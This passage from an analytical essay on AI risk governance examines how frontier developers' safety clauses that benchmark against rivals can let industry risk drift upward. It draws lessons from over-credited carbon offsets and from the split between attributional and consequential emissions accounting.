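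Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) expect risk to grow faster. Their University of California, Berkeley paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, given rising investment and the growing number of models released each year. In the drift example, with steps of 0.1 points, the total grows in proportion to the number of turns, so it grows exponentially over time if the number of releases does. It also grows exponentially if the allowance is a percentage. If each developer may be 5% riskier than its riskiest rival, the risk reaches 4.3% after thirty turns and 18.7% after sixty.

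Raman and colleagues think comparisons between models can be valuable for assessing marginal risk, but they object to relying on them alone, especially for open-weight models. An open release is irreversible, so it may permanently raise a post-AI baseline. They also think developers should treat a small measured increase as a reason for further testing, not as intolerable in itself. This is reasonable for a single model, because developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid sensitive tests. But it would stop the baseline from drifting only if the further tests compared the model with something older than the latest releases.

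Williams and colleagues, writing in October 2025, distinguish sudden from gradual erosion of standards. The sudden kind, which the three-developer example illustrates, is a race to the bottom. One company abandons its safeguards, the others fear a competitive disadvantage, and the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. In the gradual kind, which the drift example illustrates, each company judges its own small increase in risk reasonable and nobody tracks the total. A sudden collapse is easy to notice, and Williams and colleagues expect the public to react more slowly to gradual erosion.

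They present both as plausible scenarios, not as events that have happened, and they mention some pressures in the other direction. A reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff. Weakening a safeguard can also increase a company's legal exposure, because a company that once guarded against a danger can hardly claim later that the danger was unforeseeable. These pressures probably matter most for the companies with the best reputations. In the drift example, one careful developer that stays at 1% doesn't stop the other two from repeatedly overtaking each other until they reach 4%.

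The April 2026 review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry, and that comparisons with competitors may make this worse while giving a false sense of safety. It raises the question of how to define risk so that companies' figures are comparable and also reveal a build-up across the industry. The review classifies the problem as a shortcoming in implementation, a category it uses where experts already broadly agree on what to do. That seems optimistic, because the companies' policies differ on whether a rival's conduct belongs in the baseline at all, and more diligent implementation won't settle that.

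### What the companies' clauses would allow

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI for reserving the right to adjust its requirements in response to a rival, but the conditions on that right matter just as much. OpenAI has to stay more protective than the other developer, so in the drift example it could approach the riskiest rival's level of risk but never exceed it. If every developer followed this condition, the maximum would stop rising.

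The condition also prevents two companies from using each other as an excuse, because each would have to be more protective than the other. If all three developers in the standing example had adopted OpenAI's clause, they could all use it to justify being unguarded only if a developer outside the group were less protective than any of them. Otherwise, the least protective of the three would have nobody to point to.

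In practice, each company makes this judgement about itself. Given the bias that Williams and colleagues warn of, two companies could each sincerely believe itself to be the more protective one.

The condition doesn't prevent other developers from becoming almost as risky as the worst one. Suppose one reckless company poses a 4% risk and two careful ones pose 1% each. The careful companies could each raise their risk to 3.9% and still be more protective than the reckless one. If attackers always use the most dangerous model, the total stays at 4%. If the three fail independently, the total rises from 5.9% to 11.3%. OpenAI also requires that an adjustment not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. That should rule out the increase to 11.3%, but OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully" or commit to restoring its safeguards if the reckless company later improves.

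Anthropic's clause of October 2024, since replaced, offered less protection against circularity because it allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast and did not require it to stay more protective than the other developer. Three companies with that clause could each have used forecasts about the others to justify themselves before any of them had released anything. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, left other advanced AI systems out of its baseline, so the 2024 clause was a move in the direction that worried Alaga and Chen.

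According to Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, some measures would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". If each of twelve other organisations independently has a 95% chance of providing such protection, the chance that all twelve do is only 54%. The company doesn't promise to drop its own measures if another organisation fails to adopt them, but even in a field this careful, there is a 46% chance that it could point to at least one that has failed to.

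Clauses can also interact when none of them is circular on its own. Meta's test is whether a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", so if two companies release equally capable models together, neither model counts as unique. Williams and colleagues add that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks for models below its critical threshold, which may make it more willing to release them with weaker safeguards. Other companies that compare themselves with Meta could then weaken their own safeguards. Microsoft, for example, considers what a model adds to the open-weight models already available, so a release that Meta justified by its benefits could become part of Microsoft's baseline.

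### Ways out of the circle

The three developers could openly make their promises depend on one another. Each would sign a commitment to keep its safeguards, which would take effect only once all three had signed. Signing first would then be no disadvantage, and no developer would have to guess what the others will do. This is nearly enough in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma the agreement also needs inspections and penalties, because a developer would gain by signing and then cheating.

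A company that refuses to sign can block such an agreement. The others could let it take effect with two signatures, but in the three-developer example those two would pay for safeguards while the third kept the risk at 3%. Partial agreements work better when the risks are separate. If three developers each pose an independent 1% risk and two of them eliminate theirs, the total falls from 2.97% to 1%.

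Several 2026 proposals for pacing AI development take this approach. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November, proposes shared safety standards, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by developers combined with government intervention. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that the November proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. An industry-wide agreement to slow down could also face antitrust challenges, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

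A regulator could instead let developers compare themselves only with rivals that comply. This rule would exclude unguarded rivals from the baseline, so each unguarded developer in the running example would face a charge of 3%, whatever the others did. Only the outcome with three guarded models would be self-consistent. The EU's rule on reference models has a similar effect.

This rule works only if "comply" means meeting a standard that doesn't depend on comparisons with other developers. If a rival counts as compliant because it is within 0.1 points of another compliant rival, the drift starts again. Supporters of added-risk accounting will also object that if one developer ignores the rule, the other two must keep safeguards that don't reduce the total risk. In return, the regulator needs to make only one company comply to eliminate the risk, rather than three under the counterfactual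 rule.

The remaining option is for a government to set the standard. A limit on each developer's own risk doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so the developer can't point to them to justify exceeding it. A fixed baseline has the same advantage, as long as the companies can't revise it themselves. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, but warn that regulators might have to estimate the risks themselves, because companies would have a reason to report low estimates.

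Governments can also base their limits on one another's. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Copying alone is harmless, as the matching row of the drift table shows. But if each government sets a limit slightly more lenient than its most lenient competitor's to keep its companies competitive, the limits will drift as the companies' baselines did.

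*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies racing for a prize while sharing the danger. In its baseline scenario, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The paper takes both figures from judgements in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they illustrate the idea but don't show that it would work. Even 40% is forty times a 1% budget. The paper's own calculations compare how companies behave when they race with how they behave when they coordinate. In every case it reports, removing the contest for the prize first closes most of the gap. A common standard would stop companies from using worse rivals as an excuse, but they would still want to win.

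## Whether a counterfactual can be checked: the record of carbon offsets

A counterfactual charge depends on how much risk there would be without the developer, which nobody can observe. The developer usually estimates this risk itself, and it gains if the estimate is high. Carbon offset markets have operated under similar conditions for more than two decades, and researchers have since checked many of the estimates.

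An offset project is meant to reduce emissions, for example by protecting a forest or replacing coal power with wind. It earns credits, each standing for one tonne of carbon dioxide:

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions

The baseline is what emissions would have been without the project. Buyers can use the credits to emit more under a legal limit, or to claim that they have cancelled out some of their emissions. The largest programme is the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which the UN set up under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol so that rich countries could meet part of their emissions targets by paying for reductions in poorer ones.

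A project is "additional" if it would not have happened without the money from selling credits. If it would have happened anyway, it deserves none. Certifiers commonly use three tests:

- **Investment.** The project's rate of return must fall short of a benchmark without credits and exceed it with them.
- **Barriers.** Something other than low profit, such as a lack of trained engineers, must stand in the way, and the credits must help to overcome it.
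- **Common practice.** Similar projects must not already be widespread in the area without credits.

The project's owner supplies much of the evidence. Suppose the benchmark return is 12% and a wind farm would earn 13% without credits. By forecasting slightly weaker winds, the owner can report 11% without credits and 12.5% with them, and pass the test. Calel, Colmer and colleagues note in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (2025) that CDM applicants often left out the data behind such calculations, and that the authorities could not verify the results even when applicants gave details.

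### Credits from nothing

Suppose a forest would release 100,000 tonnes a year without protection, and a project cuts this to 80,000. The project should receive 20,000 credits. If the owner persuades the certifier that the forest would have released 200,000 tonnes, the project receives 120,000 credits, 100,000 of which correspond to no reduction. If buyers emit an extra tonne for every credit, the project raises global emissions by 100,000 tonnes.

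At $5 a credit, the owner earns $600,000 instead of $100,000. The buyer gains too, because a false credit is as useful to it as a genuine one and a plentiful supply keeps the price down. It therefore has little reason to check the credits, unlike a buyer of wheat, who will complain if a tonne weighs half a tonne. The certifier also earns more by issuing more credits. The people harmed by climate change lose, and they take no part in the sale. The economist Andreas Kontoleon told AFP (2023) that the market was "essentially unregulated" and gave sellers perverse incentives to generate huge numbers of credits.

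### Wind farms that needed no help

Calel and colleagues studied 1,346 Indian wind farms, of which 476 had registered for CDM credits. They wanted to know how many of the 476 would have gone ahead anyway, but they avoided estimating any farm's profits. They looked instead for an uncredited farm that someone had built in the same state and year, and that was no larger, no windier and no closer to the electricity grid. Such a farm should have been no more profitable than the credited one. If V is a farm's expected profit without credits and R is the least that an investor will accept, then

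V(credited farm) ≥ V(uncredited farm) ≥ R

The second inequality holds because somebody built the uncredited farm. The credited farm therefore didn't need the credits. In one pair from 2011, the CDM supported a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi, in Gujarat. Ten miles away, another company built a 7.5-megawatt farm without it, in a less windy place and three miles farther from a substation.

At least 257 of the 476 credited farms failed this test, and they accounted for 52% of the credits. The CDM did worse than a lottery would have. The true number is probably higher, because the test misses farms that didn't need credits if they have no inferior neighbour.

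The result held when Calel and colleagues repeated the comparison within single villages and among farms with the same turbine manufacturer. Farms can still differ in ways the data don't show, such as the terms of a loan. But they calculate that, to overturn the result, a hidden factor would have to be almost perfectly correlated with both a farm's need for credits and the CDM's decisions. They also accept that the other credited farms could in theory have made up the loss by encouraging further construction, but those farms would have to be responsible for half of India's uncredited wind capacity, which is hard to believe.

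### Plants that made more waste gas

HFC-23 is a by-product of making a common refrigerant, and under the Kyoto rules a tonne of it counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Without credits or regulation, a factory has no commercial reason to destroy the gas, so projects that destroyed it were very likely additional. But the factories could influence their own baselines. If a factory makes an extra tonne of HFC-23 and destroys it, actual emissions are the same as if it had never made the gas, but the baseline rises by 11,700 tonnes. At $10 a credit, the extra credits are worth $117,000. Öko-Institut (2005), a German research institute, warned early on that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant cost to make.

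Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. The CDM's board tightened the rules, but most plants never applied the new version, because demand for credits had disappeared and the plants had stopped issuing them.

Even so, HFC-23 projects did best when Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects:

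| Type of project | Share of credits that were real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the US | 0% |
| All of these | about 16% |

The two zeros are slightly harsh, because Probst and colleagues counted a finding of no statistically significant reduction as no reduction. The table also covers only about a fifth of all credits issued. But 812 million of the 972 million credits examined probably represented no real reduction, and a few generous corrections would not make up that shortfall.

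In one of the cookstove studies, researchers randomly chose which of 187 Indian households would get a new stove. The other households provided the most trustworthy kind of baseline, because they showed what would have happened without the new stoves. Firewood use did not differ significantly between the two groups, and 40% of the households with new stoves kept using their old ones.

### The argument over forests

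Nobody assigns forests to protection at random, and researchers have argued over the baselines for forest protection projects more than over any others. Under the older rules, a project's owner chose a nearby "reference area", measured past deforestation there, and used it to forecast how much the protected forest would have lost without protection.

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, compared this forecast with what later happened elsewhere. To estimate deforestation without each project, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unprotected areas where earlier deforestation had followed the same path as the project's. They examined 26 sites, of which 18 had published enough about their baselines for a full comparison, according to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds*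 (2023). Most sites had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than claimed.

Defenders of the projects criticized almost every step. The fullest reply came from Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Several of them worked for a forest-mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group for Verra's carbon standard, under which the projects issued their credits. They showed that one project in dense Congolese rainforest had a control made up mostly of savanna. They also applied stricter tests of whether the controls had tracked the projects before protection began, and 24 of the 30 controls failed. Finally, they found two calculation errors, and correcting these raised the share of genuine credits from 6.1% to 9.8%.

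Their objection to the satellite maps could matter far more. If the maps detect a fraction d of real clearing and wrongly mark a fraction f of intact forest as cleared, then

measured difference = true difference × (d − f)

For wet tropical forest, d is 0.83 and f is 0.002, so the maps show 83% of the true benefit. Correcting for this would raise the 9.8% to about 12%. A study of drier African regions put d at 0.19 and f at 0.08, so maps of those regions show only 11% of the benefit. If those rates applied everywhere, the 9.8% would become 89%, and the scandal would largely disappear. They would not apply to rainforest projects in Peru or Colombia, but the example shows how much a technical choice can change an estimate when nobody observed the quantity being estimated.

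Later work has answered the main objections fairly well. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. They also compared independent satellite maps of moist tropical forest with the projects' own maps in 36 project areas. The independent maps detected more clearing, a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%. Under a broader definition of forest, the two did not differ significantly. Either way, insensitive maps don't seem to explain the gap, although project owners rarely publish the figures needed to repeat the check in their reference areas.

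Another objection is that outsiders overlook local threats, such as a land dispute, that led people to set up a project. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked how strong such a hidden threat would have to be to explain the inflated claims. The 23 projects they could compare had overclaimed by a factor of 3.9. The strongest influence they could measure was travel time to the forest. If a hidden factor were equally strong, 13 of the 23 projects would still have inflated claims, and if it were three times as strong, six would.

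These research groups overlap, as West co-authored the Swinfield paper. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, by a separate team, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries. According to Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities*, forest that the projects had actually preserved could account for only 13.2% of the credits.

Swinfield and colleagues found that 36 of the 44 projects had reduced deforestation, though the reduction was statistically clear for only 12. But together the 44 had claimed 10.7 times the reduction that the evaluations supported. Nine large projects caused much of the excess, and without them the ratio falls to about four.

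Swinfield and colleagues traced the excess to the owners' choice of reference area and forecasting method. Reference areas tended to be easier to reach than the project forests. In one Peruvian case, the average journey was 14 hours for the reference area and 25 for the project. Owners could also choose among several approved forecasting methods, and for most projects a different one, or the same one with different settings, would have given a more credible baseline.

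### Repairs

One remedy is to use a standard baseline instead of letting the owner choose one. California did this for forest management by comparing each project with the average carbon stored in similar forests in its region. But even an accurate average can reward owners for changing nothing if they can choose whether to join. Suppose half the forests in a region store the equivalent of 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide an acre and half store 120. The average is 100, so owners of the denser forests can join and collect 20 credits an acre without changing anything, while the others stay out. Probst and colleagues report that the land in California's programme had seen less logging than average for decades before it joined. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over‑crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, recalculated the averages for more closely matched types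 of forest and estimated that 29.4% of the credits they analysed were excess.

Newer rules for tropical forests set one baseline for a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, from its average deforestation over the previous five or six years. Analysts with no stake in the number of credits calculate it. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement, but the method still assumes that past deforestation predicts future deforestation. In jurisdictions without projects, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. Governments may also be more willing to join when they expect deforestation to fall anyway. Swinfield and colleagues would issue credits only after comparing the project with matched, unprotected forest over the same years.

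The UN's new carbon market, under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, requires deliberately cautious baselines. UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, which came into force in May 2025, allows a method to base its baseline on the best available technology, the best-performing comparable activities, or existing or past emissions. A method that uses existing or past emissions must cut its baseline in the first year by at least 10% of the claimed reduction, or by more if the estimate is very uncertain. From the second year, under all three options, the cut generally has to grow by at least 1% of baseline emissions a year. The resulting baseline must also stay below a cautious estimate of business as usual, which the project has to recalculate every year.

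For the invented forest, the minimum first-year cut would be 10% of 120,000, which leaves 108,000 credits where only 20,000 are justified. A small fixed cut helps with small errors, but correcting a tenfold exaggeration, like the one Swinfield and colleagues found, depends almost entirely on the business-as-usual estimate, which is another counterfactual. In *CMW inputs to SBM on the Baseline standard* (2025), the campaign group Carbon Market Watch objected that the draft's cut appeared too low to meet its stated aim. Carbon Market Watch (2025) also points out that no binding rule requires rigorous baselines for credits that countries trade directly with one another under Article 6.2.

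It is too early to know how well the Article 6.4 rules work. In June 2026, Global Forest Coalition objected in *First UN Paris Agreement “High-Integrity” Carbon Credits Linked to Myanmar Junta* (2026) that the first credits came from a project run through institutions controlled by Myanmar's military government.

### What carries over to AI developers

An AI company that reports only its added risk benefits from a high baseline, much as the forest owner does. The owner subtracts actual emissions from the baseline to calculate credits, while the company subtracts the baseline from the actual risk to calculate its charge. Suppose the total risk is 3% and would be 2.4% without the company, so its counterfactual charge is 0.6%. If the company estimates that its rivals alone would create a risk of 2.9%, its charge falls to 0.1%. Overstating the baseline by about a fifth has reduced the charge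 to a sixth of its correct value.

The company can also choose among defensible methods, as the forest owners could. Estimates of how far open models trail the leaders range from 64 days to ten months, depending on the test, and a company that wants a small charge can cite the shortest. It can also choose when to use the comparison, because most safety policies that mention rivals permit it without requiring it. Suppose a company's estimates of its rivals' risk are right on average, but each is half a percentage point too high or too low, equally often. If the company uses the comparison only when the estimate is too high, every baseline it uses will be half a point too high.

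The waste gas case has a counterpart in AI. Once a company has published the weights of a dangerous model, it can truthfully report that its next, equally dangerous model adds little to what is already available.

Some of the repairs would help with this. An independent body could estimate the risk from each group of developers, so that no company chose its own baseline, and a regulator could deduct a margin for caution from each baseline. Neither would fix the adding-up problem. In the three-developer example, each company's baseline is correctly 3% and its charge is zero. If the regulator cuts every baseline by 10%, to 2.7%, each company is charged 0.3%. The charges total 0.9%, which is within the 1% budget, but the true risk is still 3%.

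The biggest difference is that forests have comparison plots. Researchers caught the inflated baselines because they could watch thousands of unprotected hectares over the same years. No one can observe a second world without a particular AI company, and years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of a rare event. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90%. If it is 3%, the chance is still 74%. Ten safe years would barely help a regulator tell whether the industry was within its risk budget or at three times the limit, let alone how much risk one company had added.

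Even with comparison plots, estimates for individual projects were rough. Probst and colleagues looked at 26 forest projects that two teams had each evaluated. One team judged 10.5% of the credits genuine and the other team judged 18.5% genuine, and their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated. A buyer of forest credits can spread this uncertainty over many projects or wait for the evidence before paying, but a regulator can't average over many catastrophes or wait for the first one.

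The method that Calel and colleagues used on wind farms may be the most useful for AI, because it can expose a false claim without estimating the counterfactual. If a company says it can't afford a safeguard that a smaller and poorer rival already uses, the claim is doubtful. If it says attackers could get the same help from a competitor's model, a controlled trial could refute this by showing that volunteers do much worse with that model than with the company's own. A regulator could refuse to deduct anything for rivals until a company's claim had at least passed such tests, chosen by someone other than the company.

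## Whether a budget needs shares or consequences

Even an accurate estimate of the risk a company adds could be the wrong kind of number for checking a budget. Researchers have argued over a similar problem since the late 1990s in life-cycle assessment, the accounting of a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Analysts use attributional assessment to assign each product a share of existing emissions, and consequential assessment to estimate how a particular decision would change total emissions.

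Gillenwater (2025) also explains in *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting* that analysts calculate a share for an entity, such as a company or a country, and a consequence for an action, such as subsidising a solar plant. Path shares and Shapley values resemble attributional figures because they divide an existing total. A counterfactual charge is a consequential figure, and the action is the company's presence in the market.

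### A new factory on the grid

Nobody can trace the electricity a factory uses to a particular power station. An analyst therefore calculates the factory's share of emissions using the average emission factor, which is the grid's total emissions divided by the electricity it supplies. Estimating how much the factory changes emissions requires the marginal emission factor, which is the emissions per kWh of the plants that generate more electricity because the factory has opened.

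Suppose a small grid supplies three factories, each of which uses 100 million kWh a year. Half the electricity comes from coal, at 800 g of carbon dioxide per kWh, and half from sources that emit nothing. Emissions average 400 g per kWh and total 120,000 tonnes a year. A fourth factory of the same size opens. If the coal plants have spare capacity and meet the extra demand, the marginal factor is 800 g per kWh. If they already run at full capacity and a dam with spare water meets the extra demand, the marginal factor is zero.

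| With four factories | Coal meets extra demand | Dam meets extra demand |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | 200,000 t | 120,000 t |
| Average per kWh | 500 g | 300 g |
| Each factory's share | 50,000 t | 30,000 t |
| Sum of the four shares | 200,000 t | 120,000 t |
| Fall in the total if any one factory closed | 80,000 t | 0 t |
| Sum of the four falls | 320,000 t | 0 t |

The shares always add up to the total. If E is the grid's emissions, Q is all the electricity it supplies and qᵢ is the amount that factory i uses, then

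Σ qᵢ × (E ÷ Q) = E

The consequential figures do not have this property. When coal meets extra demand, each factory's calculation removes the dirtiest 100 million kWh, so the four figures add up to more than the grid emits. When the dam meets it, each factory can truthfully report that closing would not change emissions, even though the coal plants emit 120,000 tonnes. The factories are complements in the first case and substitutes in the second, like the three developers in the standing example.

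The marginal factor also depends on how far ahead the analyst looks. In the short term, new demand changes the output of existing plants, whose emissions analysts call the operating margin. Over several years, it also affects which plants companies build, and the emissions of those new plants are the build margin. If the operating margin is 800 g and the build margin is zero, weighting them equally gives a marginal factor of 400 g, while a weight of three quarters on the operating margin gives 600 g. GHG Protocol, which sets widely used standards for companies' emissions reports, summarises respondents' comments on such weights in *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026).

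A counterfactual charge, which holds rivals unchanged, is closer to an operating margin. It accounts for attackers who would switch to models that rivals already offer, but not for new models that rivals would build to win the absent company's customers.

### Biofuels and the dispute of 2014

The difference between the methods became hard to ignore when governments started rewarding biofuels for their lower emissions. *The Climate Impacts of Bioenergy Systems Depend on Market and Regulatory Policy* (2010) reports that American and European policies used standards based on fuels' life-cycle emissions, and that regulators had used both methods. According to Ecometrica's *Consequential and attributional approaches to LCA*, carbon reports on biofuels tended not to distinguish between the two methods.

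Suppose, with invented numbers, that a journey on petrol emits 100 units and the same journey on a crop-based fuel emits 60, counting the farm, the refinery and the vehicle. An attributional comparison shows a 40% saving. But if farmers grow the fuel crop on land that used to produce food, food prices rise and farmers elsewhere may clear forest to grow more. If the clearing releases 70 units, switching from petrol raises emissions by 30. The attributional figure omits these 70 units because the cleared forest isn't part of the fuel's supply chain.

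*The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* (Brander, 2021) gives a real example from Scotland. Whisky distillers began burning their leftover grain in place of fossil fuels, which lowered the emissions in their own accounts. Livestock farmers who had used the grain as feed had to buy soy instead, and growing more soy contributes to deforestation abroad.

In 2014, Richard Plevin, Mark Delucchi and Felix Creutzig broadened this concern into a general criticism, using biofuels as a main example. They argued that analysts should not use attributional assessment to judge whether a change in energy use would help the climate, because the results mislead policymakers. *Is Attributional Life Cycle Assessment Misleading in Policy-Making* (2014), a feature from the publisher Wiley, calls their argument provocative and notes that several researchers wrote letters in reply.

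*Can the Predictions of Consequential Life Cycle Assessment Be Tested* (Dale and Kim, 2014) raised probably the hardest problem for the consequential side. Nobody can observe how much forest farmers would have cleared without a biofuel policy, just as nobody can observe an offset project's baseline. But an attributional figure has the same problem if someone uses it to predict a policy's effects. Relying on the 40% saving amounts to predicting that farmers will clear no extra forest, which is also untestable and less plausible.

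In *Response to “On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA”*, Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2014) called the arguments in Sangwon Suh and Yi Yang's critique straw men. They pointed out that their original article had warned that modelling markets adds uncertainty and that different models can produce conflicting but equally plausible results.

Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues (2022), in *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment*, object that many arguments against attributional assessment assume that consequences are the only proper basis for a decision. They think a buyer may reasonably choose simply the product with the lowest impact, and that attributional figures also help show which stage of a product's life contributes most. *Social responsibility is always consequential*, a letter from a separate exchange, argues instead that a socially responsible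 decision-maker must always take responsibility for the consequences, and may also accept responsibility for other activities in the supply chain.

That is a disagreement about responsibility. A regulator doesn't need to settle it to check a budget, because the check only requires comparing emissions with the cap.

### How companies may have to report both

Companies that report their emissions face the same choice of method. *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight* (Worland, 2026) describes executives who talk openly until carbon accounting comes up, then become guarded or go quiet.

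GHG Protocol is revising its standards and proposes to keep the two methods apart. Under the plan in GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026), a company's report could contain up to four statements:

| Statement | Method |
|---|---|
| Emissions from operations and the value chain, following physical flows of goods and energy | Attributional |
| Emissions according to the company's purchasing contracts | Attributional |
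| Effects of particular actions, such as a project at a supplier, compared with what would have happened otherwise | Consequential |
| Indicators in other units, such as money spent on climate projects | Neither |

The white paper acknowledges that attributional totals can give the wrong signals. If new regulation makes the grid cleaner, a company's reported emissions from electricity may fall even though the company has done nothing. GHG Protocol would still not adjust that total, and would report the effects of the company's own actions in the third statement. Its proposed rules for purchased electricity also stay attributional, according to its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026).

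In July 2026, GHG Protocol (2026) advised that companies wanting to start early should report the categories separately, "without netting between categories". A company that emits 100,000 tonnes and prevents 30,000 tonnes elsewhere would therefore report both numbers instead of the net figure of 70,000.

Brander describes problems with British government guidance that allowed netting. Companies could subtract the landfill emissions they avoided by recycling waste. The resulting totals were unsuitable for a carbon budget because they didn't add up to actual emissions. For example, if the landfill operator's reported emissions had already fallen, the same reduction would count twice. The totals also didn't show the full change that recycling had caused.

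The plan could still change. In March, GHG Protocol had not decided whether to require the new statements, though it reports strong support for separate statements in early feedback. It is merging its corporate standards with one from the International Organization for Standardization. It expects to consult the public on a draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the result in the last quarter of 2028.

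AI companies could adopt the same practice. Anthropic would then have to rate absolute and marginal risk separately, instead of giving each threat one overall rating, as it did in February 2026.

### Budget checks and release decisions

Suppose a regulator caps the small grid's emissions at 180,000 tonnes. Before the fourth factory opens, the total is 120,000. Using the average of 400 g, the regulator expects the factory to add 40,000 tonnes and approves it. If coal meets the extra demand, the total rises to 200,000 tonnes, above the cap. The regulator would have forecast this correctly with the marginal factor. But if it later checks the cap by adding up the four factories' consequential figures, it gets 320,000 tonnes, when the actual total is 200,000.

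A regulator could make the same mistakes in the standing example. If it treated a path share of 1% as a forecast, it would expect one developer's withdrawal to cut the risk from 3% to 2%, but the risk would actually stay at 3%. The regulator could predict this correctly from the counterfactual charges, but it couldn't add them up to check the budget.

No cleverer formula can avoid this. A single charge cᵢ that did both jobs would have to meet two conditions:

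cᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖i) for every developer i

Σ cᵢ = v(N)

The first condition determines every charge, so the charges can't be adjusted if they fail the second. When developers' risks are nearly independent, both conditions almost hold and one number is good enough.

In *Response to “Attributional life cycle assessment”*, Brander (2015) gives the two methods the same roles for carbon, arguing that additivity is "essential" for keeping total emissions under a threshold, but that anyone choosing how to cut emissions should use a consequential method. An AI regulator could likewise use shares to set each developer's limit and estimate consequences before ordering a withdrawal.

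Subtracting a benefit from a share would repeat the British mistake. Suppose a developer's path share is 1%. Its model also helps defenders repair software, which lowers the combined risk through its two rivals' systems from 2% to 1.6%, so the true total is 2.6%. If the developer deducts the 0.4 points and reports 0.6%, the three reports add up to only 2.2%, because the rivals' figures already include the benefit.

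The 0.6% may not be the developer's counterfactual charge either. If 70% of the risk through its model would have moved to rivals, the total without the developer would be 2% + 0.7% = 2.7%, which makes its counterfactual charge −0.1%. The reported figure is wrong both for the budget and for deciding whether the developer should withdraw.

### Shares rest on conventions too

Finnveden and colleagues reject the common claim that attributional figures for all the world's products would add up to the world's total impact. Assessments of diesel, of a truck that runs on it, and of a waste service that uses the truck all include the emissions from burning the same diesel, so adding the three together counts those emissions three times.

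A second problem arises when one process makes several products. Suppose a refinery emits 100 tonnes and makes only diesel and petrol. Splitting the emissions by energy content gives diesel 60 tonnes and petrol 40, while splitting them by revenue gives diesel 70 and petrol 30. If the diesel analyst uses revenue and the petrol analyst uses energy, the shares add up to 110 tonnes, and if they swap methods, the shares add up to 90. Finnveden and colleagues accept that shares can add up to the total, but only if everybody follows the same rules about which products to include, where to draw the boundaries and how to divide joint emissions.

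Even attributional figures can depend on a baseline. Brander once described them as inventories of absolute emissions, but withdrew this in 2015 after other researchers showed that analysts need a baseline to separate human effects from natural ones. For farmland that was once forest, the baseline could be a world in which people never existed, or one in which they stopped farming today and the trees grew back. Suppose regrowth would absorb one tonne of carbon dioxide a year for 20 years. Under the second baseline, an analyst would assign 20 tonnes to the first 20 years of crops for preventing that regrowth, and could assign the same 20 tonnes again to the next 20 years of crops. Brander therefore doubts that this baseline suits attributional assessment.

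Specialists still disagree about how to count forest carbon. Accounting Today's *Dispute over counting forest carbon roils global standard-setter* (2026) reports that a scientist resigned from the World Resources Institute amid a disagreement over GHG Protocol's rules for it. GHG Protocol is inviting proposals on the subject until February 2027.

Path shares need a baseline as well, because a risk budget covers only catastrophes that AI causes. If an attacker uses a model but would have succeeded without any AI, the attack shouldn't count. Path shares are also harder to check than emissions, because a grid operator can compare total emissions with the fuel that power stations burn, but nobody can measure the total risk from AI.

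Shares can still be useful for a budget despite these objections. If a regulator imposes one rule for dividing a known total, the shares will add up to that total, even if the rule treats some developers unfairly. The danger is that if each company chooses its own rule, the shares may add up to less than the total. Suppose attackers need two companies' models together, and the resulting risk is 1.4%. One company divides the risk according to how many steps each model performs, the other according to how difficult the steps are, and each calculates its own share as a third. They report about 0.47% each, or 0.93% in all, which is within a 1% budget. If both had used the same rule, their shares would have added up to 1.4%, which exceeds the budget.

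## Which charge gives the right incentive

A regulator can also collect a charge as money, and developers will then try to reduce it. Whether reducing it makes the world safer depends on how the charge changes with their actions. Economists have studied this question for about a century, mostly using pollution as the example.

### Taxing the last unit

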